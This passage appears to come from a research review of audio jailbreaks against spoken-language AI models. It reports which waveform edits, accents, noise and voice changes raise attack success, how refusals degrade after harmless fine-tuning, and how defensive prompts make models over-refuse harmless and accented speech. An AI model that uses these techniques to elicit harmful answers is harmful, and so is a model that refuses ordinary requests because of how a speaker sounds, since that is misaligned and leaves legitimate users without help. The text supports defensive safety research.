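The filter blocked many harmless requests but barely hindered either attack. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that general-purpose moderation improved safety only slightly in tests of 12 audio models. The defensive prompt worked much better, but with it the models refused almost half of the harmless requests.

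These averages obscure the clearest evidence of a coverage problem. Waveform changes succeeded on only 1% to 3% of requests on Qwen3-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Fun-Audio-Chat, while changes of speaking manner succeeded on 24%, 32% and 44%, respectively. A developer who tested only waveform changes would have considered these three models nearly safe at this budget. Waveform changes succeeded more often than changes of speaking manner only on Audio Flamingo 3, at 62% against 55%.

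About 90% of the varied recordings in the speaking-manner attack were translations into other languages, so much of the attack's success may come from weaker refusals in those languages. Successful recordings included many accents, emotions and ages, but Feng and colleagues caution that this doesn't isolate the effect of any one trait. Repeating the attack in English alone would show how much accent and emotion matter.

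A low success rate after 20 attempts is also weak evidence that longer attacks would fail. The rate was still rising with the number of attempts, and the original audio experiments allowed 7,200. If the curve had a slope of 0.3, the 2.2% rate under the defensive prompt would reach about 52% after 7,200 attempts, but the true slope is unknown.

Adding variations in speaking manner to a training set is practical. Feng and colleagues took about 2.2 seconds to generate each new version, so 100,000 recordings would take around 60 hours at that rate. Their program could produce only 3,780 combinations of speaking manner, compared with about 56 million combinations of waveform changes. Real voices vary far more than this, though, and a model might learn to refuse requests spoken in a synthetic accent without becoming any safer when the accent is real.

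### Which changes to train on and which to hold out

A developer can't train on every possible sound change, so it would help to know which ones weaken refusals most. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested 20 edits one at a time on nine models, using synthetic speech and one answer per recording. The table shows the percentage-point change in jailbreak success rate on about 2,500 openly harmful requests. Each range covers two to four versions of the same kind of edit.

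| Kind of edit | Qwen2-Audio | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | SALMONN-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louder passages | −4 to −2 | −1 to +1 | +16 to +21 |
| Speed | −4 to +1 | −2 to +2 | −23 to +17 |
| Rising pitch within the sentence | −5 to −3 | 0 to +4 | −1 to +12 |
| Overall pitch | −5 to −3 | 0 to +8 | +6 to +24 |
| Background noise | −8 to −5 | −4 to +2 | +22 to +29 |
| Imitated celebrity voice | −5 to −4 | +1 to +8 | +12 to +20 |
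| Laughter or screaming | −4 | −8 to −7 | +21 to +23 |

The starting rates were 17%, 18% and 31%. No edit was consistently the most dangerous, even within one family of models. Rising pitch lowered the success rate by 25 to 28 points on the 7-billion-parameter SALMONN but barely changed it or raised it on the larger version. On GPT-4o, no edit added more than 1.5 points to a starting rate of 0.7%, although that test used only 262 requests.

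The models' internal activity may explain why they differ. In all three models that Cheng and colleagues examined, the audio encoder grouped recordings mainly by type of edit, not by meaning. By the eighth layer of Qwen2-Audio's language model, recordings with similar meanings were grouped together. In the smaller SALMONN, the groups for different edits remained separate up to the last layer. These findings come from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, but they suggest that developers could check whether training brings the model's internal representations of altered recordings closer to those of clean ones.

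Leaving an audio edit out of training because it looks harmless on average would be a mistake. Nineteen of the 20 edits made Qwen2-Audio safer, but when Cheng and colleagues tried 32 combinations of edits on each of 262 requests, at least one combination succeeded on 48.8% of them, compared with 13.3% for a single try with the original recording. An edit can lower the average success rate and still make a few requests succeed that would otherwise have failed. Cheng and colleagues did not submit each original recording 32 times for comparison, so some of the increase may come from sampling 32 answers instead of one.

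A second benchmark, *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), started with 1,495 spoken prompts that already contained text jailbreaks. A program automatically searched combinations of seven waveform changes for the one that made a model's answer least like a refusal. Time stretching and fading the sound in and out were the most common choices, but each of the seven made up roughly 12% to 16% of the total, and an even split would be 14%. The search therefore gives little reason to concentrate training on one or two changes.

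The results also show that fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harm. When the speech was altered, answers without a refusal phrase became more common on all five models tested, rising from 61% to 74% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 24% to 31% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. But answers that an automatic judge flagged as policy violations became less common on all five, falling from 35% to 25% on GPT-4o mini. The answers also became less relevant to the prompts, so the models may have misunderstood some of the altered speech. Neither measure is very precise, since the judge flagged 35% of GPT-4o mini's answers to unaltered speech as violations, although only 24% lacked a refusal phrase.

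Song and colleagues recommend consistency training and fine-tuning on recordings altered without changing their meaning. Neither benchmark tested such training, but their combined results suggest including a broad mixture of changes, often several at once, and measuring their effects on the particular model instead of copying a list from another model.

The same measurements can guide the choice of held-out changes, because a held-out change is informative only if it makes the untrained model less safe. If a developer held out background noise for SALMONN-13B, a low attack success rate under noise after training would be good evidence that refusals had carried over, but it would not be evidence of this for a model that noise had never made less safe. The test should hold out whole families of change, such as echo or compression, because slightly faster speech is not very different from the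 other speeds a model may have been trained on.

### Who bears the cost of mistaken refusals

Broad coverage makes the model more likely to treat unusual sound as a sign of harm. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the developer alters all the harmful recordings but only a tenth of the harmless ones. Ten of every 11 altered recordings are then harmful, so the model can do well in training by refusing anything that sounds unusual. In real use, however, nearly all noisy or accented requests are harmless.

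Many of the refusals of harmless speech would fall on people with regional or foreign accents, older speakers, people whose speech is affected by illness, and anyone with a poor microphone or a noisy home. Feng and colleagues raise a related fairness concern, that safety performance may differ across accents, ages and recording conditions. An attacker can keep trying new random augmentations until one works, but someone with a strong accent may be refused every time they repeat a harmless question, because their accent stays the same.

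The average refusal rate across all users can hide an increase for one group. If a tenth of users have an accent that raises their refusal rate on harmless requests from 2% to 12%, the overall rate rises only to 3%. A developer therefore needs to measure each group separately. Detecting an increase from 2% to 5% with 80% reliability takes roughly 600 harmless recordings per group.

In the ten-model comparison, Feng and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only on clean English speech in the style of a middle-aged man with a neutral accent, so the increase from 17.1% to 46.1% doesn't show how refusals change for other speakers. Some of these requests concerned sensitive subjects such as drugs and violence, which probably makes both rates higher than they would be for everyday questions.

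The defensive prompt's effect on harmless requests varied widely between models. On MiDashengLM, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 14% while cutting the success rate of attacks using waveform changes from 37% to 7%. On Voxtral Small, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 51%. On the smaller MOSS-Audio model, they rose from an already high 56% to 75%, but the success rate of attacks using changes of speaking manner also rose, from 12% to 22%, even though the model was refusing more often.

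Applying the same mix of audio changes to the harmless requests keeps the model from learning to treat altered sound as a sign of harm, but the two sets must also match in voices. If the harmful requests come in 20 synthetic accents and the harmless ones in a single standard voice, the model can still use accent to tell them apart.

Developers don't have to synthesize all of this harmless speech. One public collection, SD-QA, contains about 6,000 spoken factual questions from native speakers in 11 English accent regions. However, training on even this collection alone can make a model less safe.

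### Refusals after training on harmless speech

In April 2026, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reported that fine-tuning on only harmless recordings can weaken refusals, even without an attacker. The experiments used three models (Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni) and four collections of harmless speech, including SD-QA. The audio encoders stayed fixed, so only the language model changed.

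The researchers suspected that fine-tuning on harmless recordings does the most damage when the model represents them similarly to harmful ones. They ranked the harmless recordings by their distance from harmful prompts, using several measures based on meaning, sound or both, and fine-tuned each model on the closest recordings, the farthest ones or a random selection. The table shows the share of 520 harmful spoken requests that got a harmful answer after fine-tuning on parts of SD-QA.

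| Model | Before | Random quarter | Random three-quarters | Closest quarter, most damaging measure | Farthest quarter by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 5% | 5% | 33% | 87% | 3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 8% | 14% | 25% | 21% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5% | 11% | 30% | 5% |

The closest recordings were on innocuous subjects. One was a question about when the polio vaccine was developed. The most damaging measure of closeness was based on meaning alone for Kimi-Audio, but on a mixture of meaning and sound for the other two models.

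The 87% result is extreme. With the same measure, training Kimi-Audio on the closest half of the data gave 28%, and the closest three-quarters gave 17%. On a second set of harmful requests, the model that reached 87% rose only from 14% to 26%. The random selections are more typical of an ordinary developer's data, and they still made all three models less safe in most cases. A collection that trains models to reason before answering did almost no damage, perhaps because the models sometimes reconsidered while reasoning.

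Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the problem. On a spoken reasoning test, three of the weakened models changed in accuracy by −5.3, −4.0 and +0.7 points. The models seem to have kept the ability to recognize harmful requests. Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt cut harmful answers on the 520 requests to between 0% and 0.6%, even for models that had given them 24% to 66% of the time. The researchers didn't measure how many harmless requests the instruction made the models refuse, but the ten-model comparison suggests the number could be high.

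### Whether augmented refusals would last

Nobody appears to have tested whether refusals trained on augmented speech survive later fine-tuning, but there is some reason to think they might. The researchers attribute the fragility of refusals to the models having inherited them from text, with no safety training on speech to reinforce them. Training refusals on augmented speech would supply that reinforcement, possibly in the same regions where later fine-tuning weakens them.

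But when refusals have to withstand thousands of attempts, even a small increase in the chance of success per attempt can defeat them. Suppose augmented training lowers a request's *p* to 1 in 100,000, and later fine-tuning raises it to 1 in 5,000. The chance that at least one of 7,200 attempts succeeds rises from 7% to 76%. The usual safety test, which tries each request once, would almost certainly show no change, because even if all 520 test requests had the higher *p*, it would produce an average of only 0.1 harmful answers.

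In a small experiment they describe as exploratory, the researchers added background noise to the quarter of SD-QA that had raised Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers to 87%, then repeated the fine-tuning. The rate was 1% with café noise, below its original 5%, and 18% with traffic noise.

This might mean that augmentation protects refusals. But training on noisy harmless speech could also have weakened refusals mainly for noisy harmful speech, which the experiment didn't test because its harmful recordings were clean. If so, a developer who later trains on augmented harmless recordings to improve transcription or reduce mistaken refusals could undo the protection for the sounds that a Best-of-N attacker uses.

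Running the repeated attack before and after the noisy fine-tuning would distinguish these explanations. To measure how durable the refusals are, a developer could take one model that learned them from clean speech and another that learned them from augmented speech, give both the same later training, and compare their curves again.

Choosing safer data for later training helps only some models. The farthest recordings made Audio Flamingo 3 safer in every test, but Qwen2.5-Omni usually became less safe even with those. Mixing augmented refusals into each later round of training is a more direct precaution, though it too is untested for speech. The original developer can do this. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own customer calls may have no harmful recordings to include and no reason to suspect that it needs them.
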